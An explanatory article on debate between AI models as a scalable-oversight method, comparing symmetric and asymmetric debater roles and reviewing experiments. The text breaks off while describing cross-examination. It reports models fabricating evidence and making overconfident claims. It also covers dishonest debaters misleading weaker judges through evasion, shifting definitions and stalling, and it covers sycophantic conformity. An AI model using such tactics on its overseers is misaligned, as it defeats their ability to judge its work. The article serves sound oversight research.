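# Symmetric and asymmetric roles in debate between AI models

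## How debate between models works and what makes roles symmetric

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot check unaided. Two models argue about a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides which claim or answer to accept. Developers can use the decision as a verdict on a single piece of work or as a reward signal for training the debaters. The method is part of scalable oversight, the study of how weaker overseers can supervise stronger systems. In most experiments, both debaters have had the same role, but some theorists now recommend that one debater propose and support an answer while the other tests it.

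### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from the limits of human judgement. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph, and a model can learn these by imitation. People cannot perform other tasks, such as making a robot do a backflip, but can recognise when a machine does them well. On harder tasks, a model's answers can have flaws too subtle for a person to notice. A second model could point out the flaws, but its criticism may also be flawed, and so may the reply to that criticism. In a debate, the models continue this exchange until they reach a statement simple enough for the human judge to check.

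For example, a model might write a patch of several thousand lines, and an engineer who has no time to read it all must decide whether to merge it. If training rewards the model whenever the engineer approves, the model learns to write patches that look correct to a hurried reader, and some of those will be wrong.

In the 2018 game, two models debate a question in front of a judge. Both debaters see the question and each states an answer, though the two answers may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The reward is zero-sum, and each debater maximises its own chance of winning. After training, developers can skip the argument and use only the opening answer.

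Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting. They hoped that, if the claim holds, both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither debater can gain by changing only their own), because a false statement gives the opponent something to refute.

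*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) walks through such an exchange about a pull request, a code change awaiting approval. The reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The author traces the function on that input and argues that the value is right. The reviewer disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library, and denies that the library behaves as the author says. The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge now only has to look up which version the production system runs, and doesn't need to understand the patch.

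That debate is short because it follows one line of argument. A full justification of the patch would be a tree of every claim, objection and reply, far too big to show anyone. A single path through the tree can represent the rest if strong opponents chose it, much as an amateur can judge from one game of Go between professionals who is probably the better player. If the reviewer is too weak to find the bad branch, the path gives little evidence about the rest of the tree.

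Irving and colleagues analyzed this using complexity theory. They modeled the judge as an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. If one model answers a question *q* with *x* and the judge checks it without hearing from an opponent, the procedure can settle questions of the form ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) (there is some *x* that the judge accepts). These questions make up the class NP. If an opponent replies with *y*, the form becomes ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) (there is some *x* that the judge accepts whatever the opponent says). Each further statement adds a quantifier. With polynomially many statements, optimal play can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. They offered the result as an analogy and did not expect practical training to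 reach PSPACE.

The formula already gives the debaters different jobs, since one tries to get a yes from the judge and the other a no. In a worked example, Alice states how many primes lie below a large number and how many lie below half of it. Bob names the half in which the count is false, and they repeat the step in the same roles until the judge has a single number to test. The 2018 work therefore contains both symmetric roles, in a basic game where both debaters state an answer, and asymmetric roles, in a theorem where one debater makes a claim and the other contests it. The section headed "Symmetry" instead covers matched strength and the order of speaking.

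The only experiment in the 2018 paper used handwritten digits instead of language. The judge was a small classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to name a digit in advance, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. This was an encouraging result for choosing evidence against an opponent, but the debaters made no arguments.

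### Discussion among peers is something else

Many papers use "multi-agent debate" to mean a procedure with no weaker judge to persuade. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) distinguishes this newer use from debate before a judge and notes that it is also called "multi-agent deliberation". *ARLArena* (2026) describes a typical version, in which an odd number of models answer the same prompt independently. If more than half agree, the process stops. Otherwise, each model receives the distinct answers and the reasoning from the last round and answers again, until a majority agrees or the round limit is reached. In the patch example, this would be like five programmers each writing a fix, reading one another's notes and voting.

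When models discuss a question as peers, none of them wins or loses, and none has to convince a judge who knows less. They aim for a better answer from the group, but the discussion itself may contribute little to it. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) quotes Choi and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting alone explains most of the gains. That finding applies to peers who pool their answers and leaves open whether opposed argument helps a weaker judge. From here on, "debate" means only argument before a judge.

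### Consultancy, the usual comparison

Researchers measure what the opponent adds by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one model argues to the judge unopposed. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this comparison in a study with human debaters and judges. The judges answered hard questions about short stories they had not read. In the debates, two people who had read the story defended opposite answers and could reveal short quotations. In the consultancies, a single reader defended one answer, which was wrong half the time by design. The consultant had twice the space, so the judge saw as much text per round as in a debate. Judges reached 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with consultancy. The difference disappeared when GPT-4 did the arguing.

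Michael and colleagues meant the coin toss as a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, in which a model learns to sound right to someone who cannot tell whether it is. The coin toss also makes consultancy easy to beat. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used language models in all the roles and found that debate outperformed consultancy on every type of task they tried. They acknowledged that forcing consultants to argue for wrong answers probably made consultancy a weak baseline, so they also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would have given anyway. The judge was then about equally convinced by the consultant's right and wrong choices. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that an ordinary user deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in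 a similar position.

The right baseline for a debate depends on its roles. When an author and a reviewer debate a patch, removing the reviewer leaves open consultancy, in which the author presents the patch alone. If two rival programmers debate instead, the baseline is two consultants side by side who don't answer each other, which *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) calls double consultancy. Gains over these two baselines are hard to compare.

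### The features of a role

Debaters have symmetric roles when they have the same task, rules and form of reward, and differ only in their position or in who speaks first. In the story debates of Michael and colleagues, for example, a random draw gave each debater one of the two answers. Both had 750 characters a turn, and each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave to their answer. Language models in symmetric roles can share a single prompt template. The debater prompt printed in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) has blanks for the debater's name and the answer to defend.

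In the symmetric version of the code-change debate, two programmers defend rival patches for the same bug. In the asymmetric version, an author defends a patch against a reviewer, who doesn't have to write one. The versions therefore differ both in how many patches are defended and in what each debater has to do.

| | Two rival patches | One author, one reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes an answer | Both programmers | The author |
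| Who must give evidence | Each, for their own patch | The author for the patch; the reviewer for an alleged bug, if the rules demand it |
| Who chooses the point to pursue | Either, on their turn | Varies with the protocol |
| What earns reward | The judge prefers your patch | Author: acceptance. Reviewer: rejection, or a stance that the judge upholds |
| If neither side convinces | The judge picks one anyway, or may reject both | The patch stays out, if the rules say so |

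Real protocols mix these features. Kenton and colleagues tested open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it prefers and the other is assigned the opposite one. Only one debater chooses, but both have an answer to defend. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) goes further by having a proposer write a solution and a critic read it and say whether it agrees. If the solution is a code patch, the critic may tell the judge to merge it. This restores an option that many later experiments dropped. Irving and colleagues had let both debaters argue for the same answer so that neither would have to lie.

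Rules about evidence are separate from rules about who proposes. A rule can require a code author to supply tests without settling how much a reviewer must show before an alleged bug counts. In the 2018 game, exposing one flaw was enough to win, even if the opponent had made several other arguments. Courts have long experience with such rules, which they call burdens of proof.

Debate designs that give the debaters different duties can also differ in which debater controls the topic. In earlier recursive debates, where a debater breaks an argument into smaller claims (subclaims), the critic picked the subclaim to examine next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give that choice to the proposer, who makes it after the opponent has assigned a probability to each subclaim.

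Rewards vary the most. A recent repeat of the pixel experiment, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, compared three scoring rules. Under the first, the critic tries to lower the judge's confidence in the proposer's answer. The researchers worried that this makes criticism too easy and leaves the judge too doubtful. Under the second, the opponent must also name an answer and earns the difference between the two scores. This makes criticism harder, but it allows both debaters to name the same answer and then show the judge nothing useful. The third lets the opponent name an answer only after all the evidence is out. Rewards also need not be zero-sum. In a comment under *when does debate help a weak judge*, the experimenters describe a game with no reward when proposer and critic agree, except that both lose if they agree on a wrong answer. Even a zero-sum reward does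 not make the roles symmetric. Chess problems in which White must mate in three are zero-sum, but the two sides have very different tasks.

The last feature is the default verdict, the decision the judge must give when neither side has established its case. If two rival patches both crash the server, a judge who can only name a winner will accept a faulty patch, which is a false positive. Elasky and Nakasako avoided this in their experiments on code by letting the judge accept both solutions or reject both. With one author and one reviewer, the judge can always reject the solution, but someone still has to write the instruction to reject when in doubt.

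Speaking order is a weaker kind of asymmetry. Whoever speaks last can rebut without facing a rebuttal. To remedy this, Irving and colleagues suggested simultaneous statements, or two debates with the order swapped. Kenton and colleagues compared simultaneous with alternating turns and found no significant difference in the judge's accuracy.

### Unequal knowledge is a different asymmetry

Papers on debate mostly use "asymmetry" to mean the gap between the debaters and the judge. The gap may be in information, as when only the debaters have read the story under discussion. It may also be in ability, as with the mathematics and logic questions Kenton and colleagues included, where everyone saw the same text but the debaters were better at reasoning. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) measures the gap directly by testing each judge on the relevant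 topics before the debate starts.

The choice of models does not determine the debaters' roles. Two copies of one model can serve as author and reviewer, and Elasky and colleagues drew proposer and critic from the same model in each of their pairings. Conversely, two programmers with identical instructions may differ greatly in skill. If an experiment gives the reviewer a test server and the author none, it changes both their duties and their information, and either change could explain a better verdict.

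### Where the recommendation comes from

In an appendix to their paper, first released in June 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise giving the two debaters different duties. They observe that most empirical work has used symmetric debaters, "distinguished only by which debater speaks first". They write that their protocol suggests a different setup, in which debater A proposes a solution and provides evidence for it, and debater B looks for flaws and judges how plausible the evidence is. They add that, in practice, open-ended tasks require somebody to produce a solution before anyone can argue about it.

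The paper's recommendation is a reasonable extrapolation from theorems about something narrower. Neither the theorems nor any reported experiment compares the two designs. The theorems show an advantage over earlier recursive debate, where the roles were already divided, with one debater breaking up the problem and the other choosing which part to examine. The recommended critic also does more than the second debater in the theorems, who only assigns probabilities.

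If the two models, the judge, the tasks, the available information and the amount of text stay the same, does changing only the models' duties lead the judge to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones? If the verdicts also serve as training rewards, it also matters how often the trained proposer is right, regardless of what the judge thinks. The paper *debate with self play best of n optimization* uses this measure.

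One argument for dividing the duties is that symmetric debates turn vague or repetitive. For this hypothesis to hold, debaters with mirrored roles must produce vaguer or more repetitive arguments than a proposer and a critic do, those arguments must cause the judge's errors, and dividing the roles must itself fix the problem. The last condition is hard to test because changing the roles usually changes the judge's question too. With two rival patches, the engineer asks which is better, but with one author and one reviewer, the engineer asks whether the patch is correct. A judge may be better at answering one of these questions than the other, however the debaters behave.

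## Why two mirrored debaters may say little or repeat each other

In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, first posted in October 2025 and revised in November 2026, Yongqiang Chen and colleagues give a formal argument for expecting two mirrored debaters to tell a judge very little. The argument depends on what the debaters are rewarded for and hardly at all on their duties. The paper compares two common arrangements. In competitive debate, each debater defends an assigned answer and tries to get the judge to choose it. This rewards persuasion even when it is dishonest. In consensus-seeking debate, the models try to agree, as in the peer discussions described earlier, and are rewarded for agreeing even if their answer is wrong.

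### Cheap talk before a judge

In the model, a question has a yes-or-no answer. Debater A defends yes and debater B defends no. The judge has seen both opening answers, *X*, and starts with some odds that the truth is yes. Each message *m* then multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of hearing that message if the truth is yes, divided by the probability of hearing it if the truth is no. In logarithms the effects add up:

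log-odds after = log-odds before + log [p(*m*_A | yes, *X*) / p(*m*_A | no, *X*)] + log [p(*m*_B | yes, *X*) / p(*m*_B | no, *X*)]

Suppose the judge starts at even odds and debater A says, "I am certain of this." If debaters say so 90% of the time whether they are right or wrong, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, and the judge should stay at 50%. Now suppose A quotes the library's documentation, which the judge can look up. If debaters find such a quotation 80% of the time when they are right and 20% of the time when they are wrong, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. The odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, and the judge should be 80% confident in A.

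If B finds an equally good quotation for the other side, the odds return to even. If B searches and finds nothing, that failure is also four times as likely when A is right, so the odds rise to 16:1, or about 94%, provided the two searches are independent. If B repeats A's quotation, the judge learns nothing new. Repetition can do harm if a careless judge counts the quotation twice and reaches 94% from one piece of evidence.

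Models do overstate their chances in actual debates. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), researchers asked models during debates how likely they were to win. When different models faced each other, the average answer rose from 72.9% at the opening to 83.3% at the close. Even when models were told their chance was 50%, their average estimate rose to 57.1%. These averages don't show whether the eventual winners were more confident than the losers, so the likelihood ratio need not be exactly 1. But two opponents cannot both have an 83% chance of winning, and a judge who believed their estimates would be badly misled.

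Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff and don't have to be true, a subject that goes back to a 1982 paper by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. Cheap-talk games always have an uninformative, or "babbling", equilibrium, in which the debaters' words have nothing to do with the facts and the judge ignores them. A debater who began fitting its words to the facts would still be ignored, and the judge would learn nothing by starting to listen, so nobody can do better by changing course alone.

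This is true even when everyone wants the judge to be right, but in that case there is also a better equilibrium, in which the debaters say what they know. Opposed payoffs remove that better equilibrium. Under any fixed rule for turning speeches into verdicts, the debaters play a zero-sum game. If both know the answer, and a wrong debater can make every statement as easily as a right one, they play the same game whichever of them is right. A zero-sum game has only one value, so debater A wins equally often in both cases, and the judge learns nothing about who is right. Chen and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a shorter argument. They assume that debaters have unlimited ability and will make the best available case for either answer, and they conclude that the judge cannot guarantee fewer errors than by ignoring the debate.

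This argument applies only to statements that a debater can make as easily when wrong as when right. The quotation in the example is an exception because a debater who is wrong will usually fail to find one, and the judge can catch a fake. If the judge could not look up the quotation, a debater who is wrong would invent one, and the ratio would fall back to 1.

When two models keep only the points that both accept, their joint statement is a function of the full exchange, so it cannot carry more information about the truth than the exchange does. Suppose one programmer notices that a patch crashes on empty input and a colleague doubts it. If their joint report omits the crash to avoid disagreement, the person deciding whether to merge the patch never hears of it.

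### Competitive and consensus-seeking debates about errors

Chen and colleagues tested the two arrangements on ReaLMistake, a set of model responses in which people have marked the errors. In the main experiment, the models had to decide whether responses from GPT-4 contained a mistake. The responses came from three tasks, with 140 from each. GPT-4 had to write a mathematics problem that met a list of requirements, check claims against evidence, or judge whether a factual question was answerable. About 62% of the responses contained an error.

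The main measure was the F2 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged responses that are faulty) with recall (the share of faulty responses that are flagged) and gives recall more weight. The first debater and the judge were always the same model. The table shows average F2 scores over the three tasks. Its last column shows the scores for collaborative debate, a third arrangement that Chen and colleagues devised as a remedy.

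| Judge and first debater | Second debater | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B | 82.2 | 56.4 | 85.0 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o-mini | 82.2 | 80.2 | 85.5 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Mistral Small | 82.2 | 34.0 | 75.0 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral Small | 81.7 | 63.6 | 78.6 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | 82.2 | 24.9 | 79.2 | 82.1 |
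| Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | 81.7 | 57.0 | 81.6 | 84.7 |

Competitive debate did worse than a single model with every pair, and often far worse. The uninformative equilibrium cannot explain this by itself, because a judge who ignored a worthless debate would lose nothing. Something must have misled the judges. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real judges fall short of the ideal judge in their theorem. The worst case was GPT-4o-mini against DeepSeek-R1 on the answerability task. Of the 140 responses, 87 were faulty, but the printed scores imply that the judge flagged only 20 and was right about ten of those.

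The competitive debates scored lower partly because of their set-up. They covered every response, even when both models had initially agreed that it contained an error, so one model then had to argue that it did not. When Chen and colleagues held competitive debates only where the models had initially disagreed, the scores improved but stayed below the collaborative ones for every pair.

The F2 score also favors judges who flag many responses. With 62% of responses faulty, a judge who flagged everything without reading it would score about 89, higher than any average in the table. On the F1 score, which weighs precision and recall equally, that judge would get about 77, and the collaborative debates averaged between 74 and 78. So the table is good evidence that competitive debaters talked judges out of flagging real errors, but much weaker evidence that any of the debates helped judges tell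 good responses from bad ones.

Chen and colleagues also rated the transcripts for three behaviours: fabricating evidence, such as misreading the task's requirements to suit one's side; making overconfident claims, such as calling a response "fundamentally flawed" without good grounds; and redundancy, where one debater repeats the other's argument almost word for word. Fabrication and overconfidence were most common in the competitive debates, and redundancy in the consensus-seeking ones.

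In these experiments, repetition came mostly from models that were trying to agree, while models that were trying to win had other faults. This matters for the hypothesis about mirrored roles, which tends to treat vagueness and repetition as one problem. Repetition also did less harm than the other faults, since the consensus-seeking debates scored well above the competitive ones with every pair of models. When GPT-4o-mini worked with Llama, the consensus-seeking debates also beat the better of the two models working alone.

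### Opposed payoffs and identical duties

The theorem does not require the debaters to have the same job. For example, debater A could be the author of a patch and debater B its reviewer. If the author is rewarded when the judge accepts the patch and the reviewer is rewarded when the judge rejects it, their payoffs are as opposed as those of two rival programmers. If their messages affect their payoffs only through the judge's decision, the argument about zero-sum games applies to them unchanged.

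The author and reviewer can avoid this problem in two ways. The rules can make the judge count only evidence that is harder to produce for a false claim than for a true one, such as a test the judge can run. Or the reward can depend on something besides the verdict, such as a later check of whether the patch worked. Either change may seem more natural when the duties are divided, because it is clear who should supply the tests. But rival programmers could also work under both rules.

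The experiment already divided the debaters' duties in part. One had to argue that a response contained an error and the other that it did not, though neither had written the response. They used the same prompt template, but their tasks differed because the accuser needed only one real mistake to be right, while the defender had to vouch for the whole response. The judges still went wrong, which is slight evidence against the idea that a division of labour is enough, although nobody in these debates had to provide evidence before a claim could count.

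### A remedy that keeps the roles alike

To remedy this, Chen and colleagues kept the roles symmetric but changed the goal. In collaborative debate, each model still has an answer to defend, and both use the same template. But the prompt presents the task as a joint search for the truth, in which each debater should supply what the other has missed. Each debater lists two to four decisive tests, applies them to both answers, and quotes the requirements that bear on each. It also states the opponent's strongest correct point, names one way its own argument could fail, and gives a confidence level. Software marks a quotation as verified only if it matches the source exactly.

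The collaborative debates beat the competitive ones with all six pairs. In a repeat of four pairs with ten random seeds, the gap ranged from 12 to 37 points. The lead over consensus-seeking was much smaller, between about 0.5 and 2.5 points. When GPT-4o-mini and Llama worked together, they beat the better of the two alone by 2.6 or 2.1 points, depending on which one judged. GPT-4o-mini and the weaker Mistral Small together did slightly worse than GPT-4o-mini alone.

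The choice of judge also mattered less in collaborative debate. With the same two models debating, competitive debate averaged 56.4 with GPT-4o-mini as judge and 80.2 with Llama, while the collaborative scores were almost identical. In transcripts where the models initially disagreed, an independent rater found the largest share of supported claims in the collaborative debates and the largest share of contradicted claims in the competitive ones.

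It is less clear which part of the remedy caused the improvement. When Chen and colleagues removed the quotation rule, the confidence levels and the self-criticism together, the average F2 score fell only from 86.2 to 85.6. They attribute the improvement to the collaborative goal. That is plausible, but the stripped-down version also differed from competitive debate by skipping every response on which the models already agreed. Collaborative debate still outperformed competitive debate when only the competitive version skipped those responses, so skipping them cannot be the whole explanation.

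The theory behind the remedy has limited practical use. It defines a collaborative debater as one rewarded for the information its messages add about the true answer, so such a debater will inform the judge almost by definition. But to give that reward, a developer would have to know the true answer or have a good way to estimate it, and debates are held because developers lack this. The experiments avoided the problem by using prompts instead of rewards. The models were instructed to win, agree or collaborate, and they did. Models trained for many rounds on a judge's verdicts might respond quite differently to an instruction to collaborate.

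Outside error detection, the results are mixed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of competitive debate fell from 88% with a budget of four model calls to 56% with sixteen. Collaborative debate stayed at about 90%, no better than the stronger model alone. On a test of resistance to harmful requests, attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time against collaborative debate and 30% of the time against competitive debate at the largest budget.

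GPT-4o-mini gained nothing from debating itself with a third copy as judge. It averaged about 81 when the debate was collaborative and 61 when it was competitive, compared with 82 for one copy working alone. Chen and colleagues infer that the benefit of debate comes from pairing models that make different mistakes. They estimate that a judge who always sided with whichever model was right could remove more than 30% of the errors when the models came from different families, but few when they came from the same family. This counts against any debate between copies of a single model, whatever their roles.

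### Other reasons why debaters repeat each other

Some repetition comes from the arguments models choose before the debate starts. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared essays by five leading models with 1,039 human essays from 195 debates in the New York Times. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. For example, when the question was whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models replied that people should maintain basic hygiene but stop neurotically pursuing sterility. Two of the nine human writers said much the same, while others wrote about religious purification or the advertising that sustains the obsession.

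The models wrote these essays separately, so none could flatter or copy another. They were also free to choose their conclusion. Debaters with opposite answers can hardly share a main argument, so the result for supporting arguments is more relevant here. Among essays with the same main argument, 41.0% of the supporting arguments written by people were unique, compared with 9.1% of those written by models. The models tended to give general, hedged reasons where people gave concrete ones. Giving a model one writer's position, background and tone only partly improved the variety. Kim and colleagues did not study proposers and critics, but a critic that draws on the same small set of arguments as the proposer may well overlook the same flaws.

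Other repetition comes from sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree too readily. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, looked at cases where models disagreed at the start and at least one was right. When two copies of Llama 3.3 70B discussed common-sense questions without a judge, they failed to agree on the right answer in 86% of such cases. When a judge chose between their answers, it chose wrongly in 41%. The figures aren't fully comparable, because an unresolved disagreement counts as a failure only when there is no judge.

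Across the settings tested, models that echoed others more also abandoned correct answers more often, with a correlation of 0.90. This figure probably overstates the link, because echoing was scored by another model that was told to look for debaters who changed their responses to match someone else's, which is close to abandoning a correct answer.

Yao and colleagues then used prompts to set each debater's agreeableness on an eight-point scale, from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker". Pairs of peacemakers generally did worst. The best results often came from pairing one debater of each kind, which is the closest this work comes to evidence that unlike debaters help. But the two differed only in temperament and still had the same task. The pattern was also inconsistent. When Qwen and Llama debated common-sense questions, two troublemakers did best, and all 81 combinations scored within about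 three percentage points of one another.

Conformity can look like sycophancy, but it depends on how many others disagree. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield had groups of three models hold two rounds of discussion. Models changed from right to wrong answers more often than from wrong to right, and they were most likely to give up a right answer when no other model in the group shared it. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the accuracy of a group with one Llama model and two weaker Mistral models fell from 40% to 28% after discussion.

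Wynn and colleagues also tried telling each model that it would receive a payoff only for a correct answer. The harmful changes did not decrease, and in many cases they increased. Chen and colleagues' collaborative prompt did help, but it included detailed instructions about what to look for. Telling models to pursue a better goal may not be enough to change how they behave.

Debaters can also repeat each other simply because the discussion runs too long. For *Stay Focused* (Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2025), eight experts read 170 discussions in which the group's answer got worse over time. The most common problem was a lack of progress (35% of cases), followed by poor feedback (26%) and a lack of clarity (25%). The lack of progress resembles the complaint about mirrored debaters, but these models had different expert personas and were trying to agree. In 99% of cases they first agreed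 within two turns, but the protocol kept them talking for seven, so many had little left to do except reword things. The problem was most common in summarising, paraphrasing and translation, where a model can always suggest another phrasing.

Becker and colleagues also tested a setup closer to divided roles. When a discussion got worse, a fourth model joined and commented on what was going wrong, which reduced the number of deteriorating discussions by 31%. This model advised the group without opposing anyone, so it was not a critic in the sense used for debate. Still, the result suggests that a participant with a separate job can help where varied personas did not.

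### Same-role debates that helped the judge

Several symmetric debates have been informative, so opposed payoffs and identical duties don't always produce babble. An early example with language models is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Khan, Hughes and colleagues. The debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, and debates between stronger models helped weaker judges answer questions about it. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy further, because the models tended to be more convincing when they defended the correct answer. Cheap-talk theory predicts the opposite. The hidden text gives the honest debater evidence that a liar has trouble matching, like the quotation in the worked example.

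Carro and colleagues tried a harder case in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026. The two debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5 with no private text. They debated little-known scientific and technological developments, with one defending a true statement and the other a false one. Each had three turns of up to 100 words, and both spoke at the same time. The researchers chose human judges so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic.

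The human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. Judges who heard a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but the two groups started ten points apart. Debate judges finished about nine points ahead, a smaller gap than their sixteen-point rise, and their final accuracy was still not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

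Model judges gave mixed results. With no beliefs planted in advance, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The debaters had the same roles and instructions throughout, so these differences must come from the judge rather than the symmetry of the debate.

Carro and colleagues found conformity among the judges as well. Human judges did best when the researchers combined their separate votes after the debate and gave confident judges more weight, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate did not add to their accuracy. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that had to reach a consensus, judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time, while judges in the majority did so 5% of the time. Minority judges with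 a correct starting belief yielded to the majority more often than those with a false one, unless the panel mixed different models.

The experiment also had a rule to keep the debaters' positions distinct. Each had to argue consistently from a general view of the topic as well as for its specific statement. For example, one false statement was that American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s concentrated on exploratory research. The debater who defended it also had to maintain that supersonic airliners had never existed. Carro and colleagues feared that without this rule, the debaters, which were trained to be truthful, would use loose wording to drift towards the same position in different words. This ambiguity would come from honesty, though debaters can also use ambiguity as a deliberate tactic. All the debates used the rule, so the experiment cannot show how often the debaters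 would have drifted without it, or whether the human judges would still have improved.

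## Ambiguity, evasion and flaws that nobody can locate

Debaters can also use vague wording on purpose, and a team at OpenAI spent much of 2019 and 2020 looking for rules that would stop them. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the debates the team ran in the second half of 2019. Two people who understood a physics problem argued in front of a judge who did not. One honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The debaters stood in for future models. If human experts could mislead a layperson under a set of rules, expert models probably could too.

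The problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful reasoning but little mathematics. In one of them, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and then melts into that weight of water.)

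The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate. It chose this high threshold because it was looking for rules that gave honesty a clear advantage, which a small statistical lead over a baseline would not have shown. Whenever a dishonest debater found a way to win, the team changed the rules and tried again. The write-ups therefore describe how each version of the rules failed, but they give no accuracy rates for comparing the versions.

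### Evasion in free text

In the earliest debates, the two sides took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. Even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate and could question the debaters did not judge reliably. The dishonest debater would ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or answer it with another question. In a debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the level would stay the same if the ice's density varied. The opponent asked what "the density varying" meant and then raised a new question.

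Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. The debaters often ended up "repeating slightly different versions of the most compelling part of their argument". This is a familiar complaint about debates with symmetric roles, and here the repetition served to keep the discussion away from the weak part of the dishonest case.

A more attentive judge would not have solved the problem. As Barnes told Filan (2021) in an interview, a listener who hears two physicists accuse each other of a mistake cannot know which accusation to pursue. The debaters do know which one to pursue, so the rules should use that knowledge.

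Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a mathematical model in which the same kind of stalling works against a judge with a fixed amount of patience. A dishonest debater points to an unlikely problem with the right answer, and the honest debater has to use a statement to give the equally unlikely fact that removes it. In a harsher version, each objection takes several statements to answer. If the judge's patience runs out before the objections are answered, the judge relies on a first impression that may be wrong.

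The OpenAI team also noticed that a dishonest debater often set up the problem in a misleading way and then made statements that were each true. The debate seemed to go worse when the honest debater spent it attacking that set-up than when the honest debater built a case and the opponent had to attack it. The team therefore made its next rules symmetric. Both debaters moved at the same time, both had to make a positive argument, and both could attack the other's.

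This is an argument against limiting one debater to criticism. The author of a patch decides how to explain it, and a reviewer who may only raise objections has to work within that explanation. The observation came from watching debates rather than from a controlled comparison, so it isn't conclusive, but a protocol with a separate critic still needs some answer to it.

### Recursive debate

The team adopted recursive debate to stop debaters from changing the subject. The opponent picks one subclaim to attack, and the debater splits that subclaim into smaller ones. They repeat this until the judge can check the disputed subclaim, and the judge's decision on it settles the whole debate.

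This can save the judge a lot of work. Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps, one of which is wrong, and the debater splits the disputed part in half each round. An opponent who knows where the mistake is can reach it in ten rounds, and the judge checks one step instead of 1,024.

In the team's symmetric version, each debater supported a position with two to four claims. The position and claims together had to fit into 250 characters. Each debater then wrote objections to the other's claims. A debater could concede an objection, which then became part of the argument, or contest it. The next round dealt with a single contested objection. To be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater choose which one.

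### Shifting definitions and cross-examination

Recursion made ambiguity a more serious problem, because each round showed the judge a small piece of an argument without much context. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The argument depends on two meanings of "the iceberg":

| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Does its displacement increase? | Would an increase make the water spill over? |
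|---|---|---|
| The ice and the air inside it | No | Yes |
| The ice alone | Yes | Not necessarily |

Neither meaning supports both halves of the argument. But if the opponent denied that the displacement increased, the debater could say that "the iceberg" meant the ice alone. If the opponent denied that the water would spill over, the debater could say that the phrase meant the ice and the air.

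The judge couldn't simply penalise vague language, because an honest debater limited to 250 characters also has to write vaguely. When there were only two possible meanings, the opponent could ask which one applied, but real disputes had many more. "Displacement" might mean the volume of ice under the waterline or the effect of the ice's whole weight. Each clarification also used some of the judge's limited attention.

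The team's remedy was cross-examination, which relies on the fact that developers can save a copy of a model at any moment. It works as follows:

1. A debater makes a claim, and the system saves a copy of that debater as it was just after making it.
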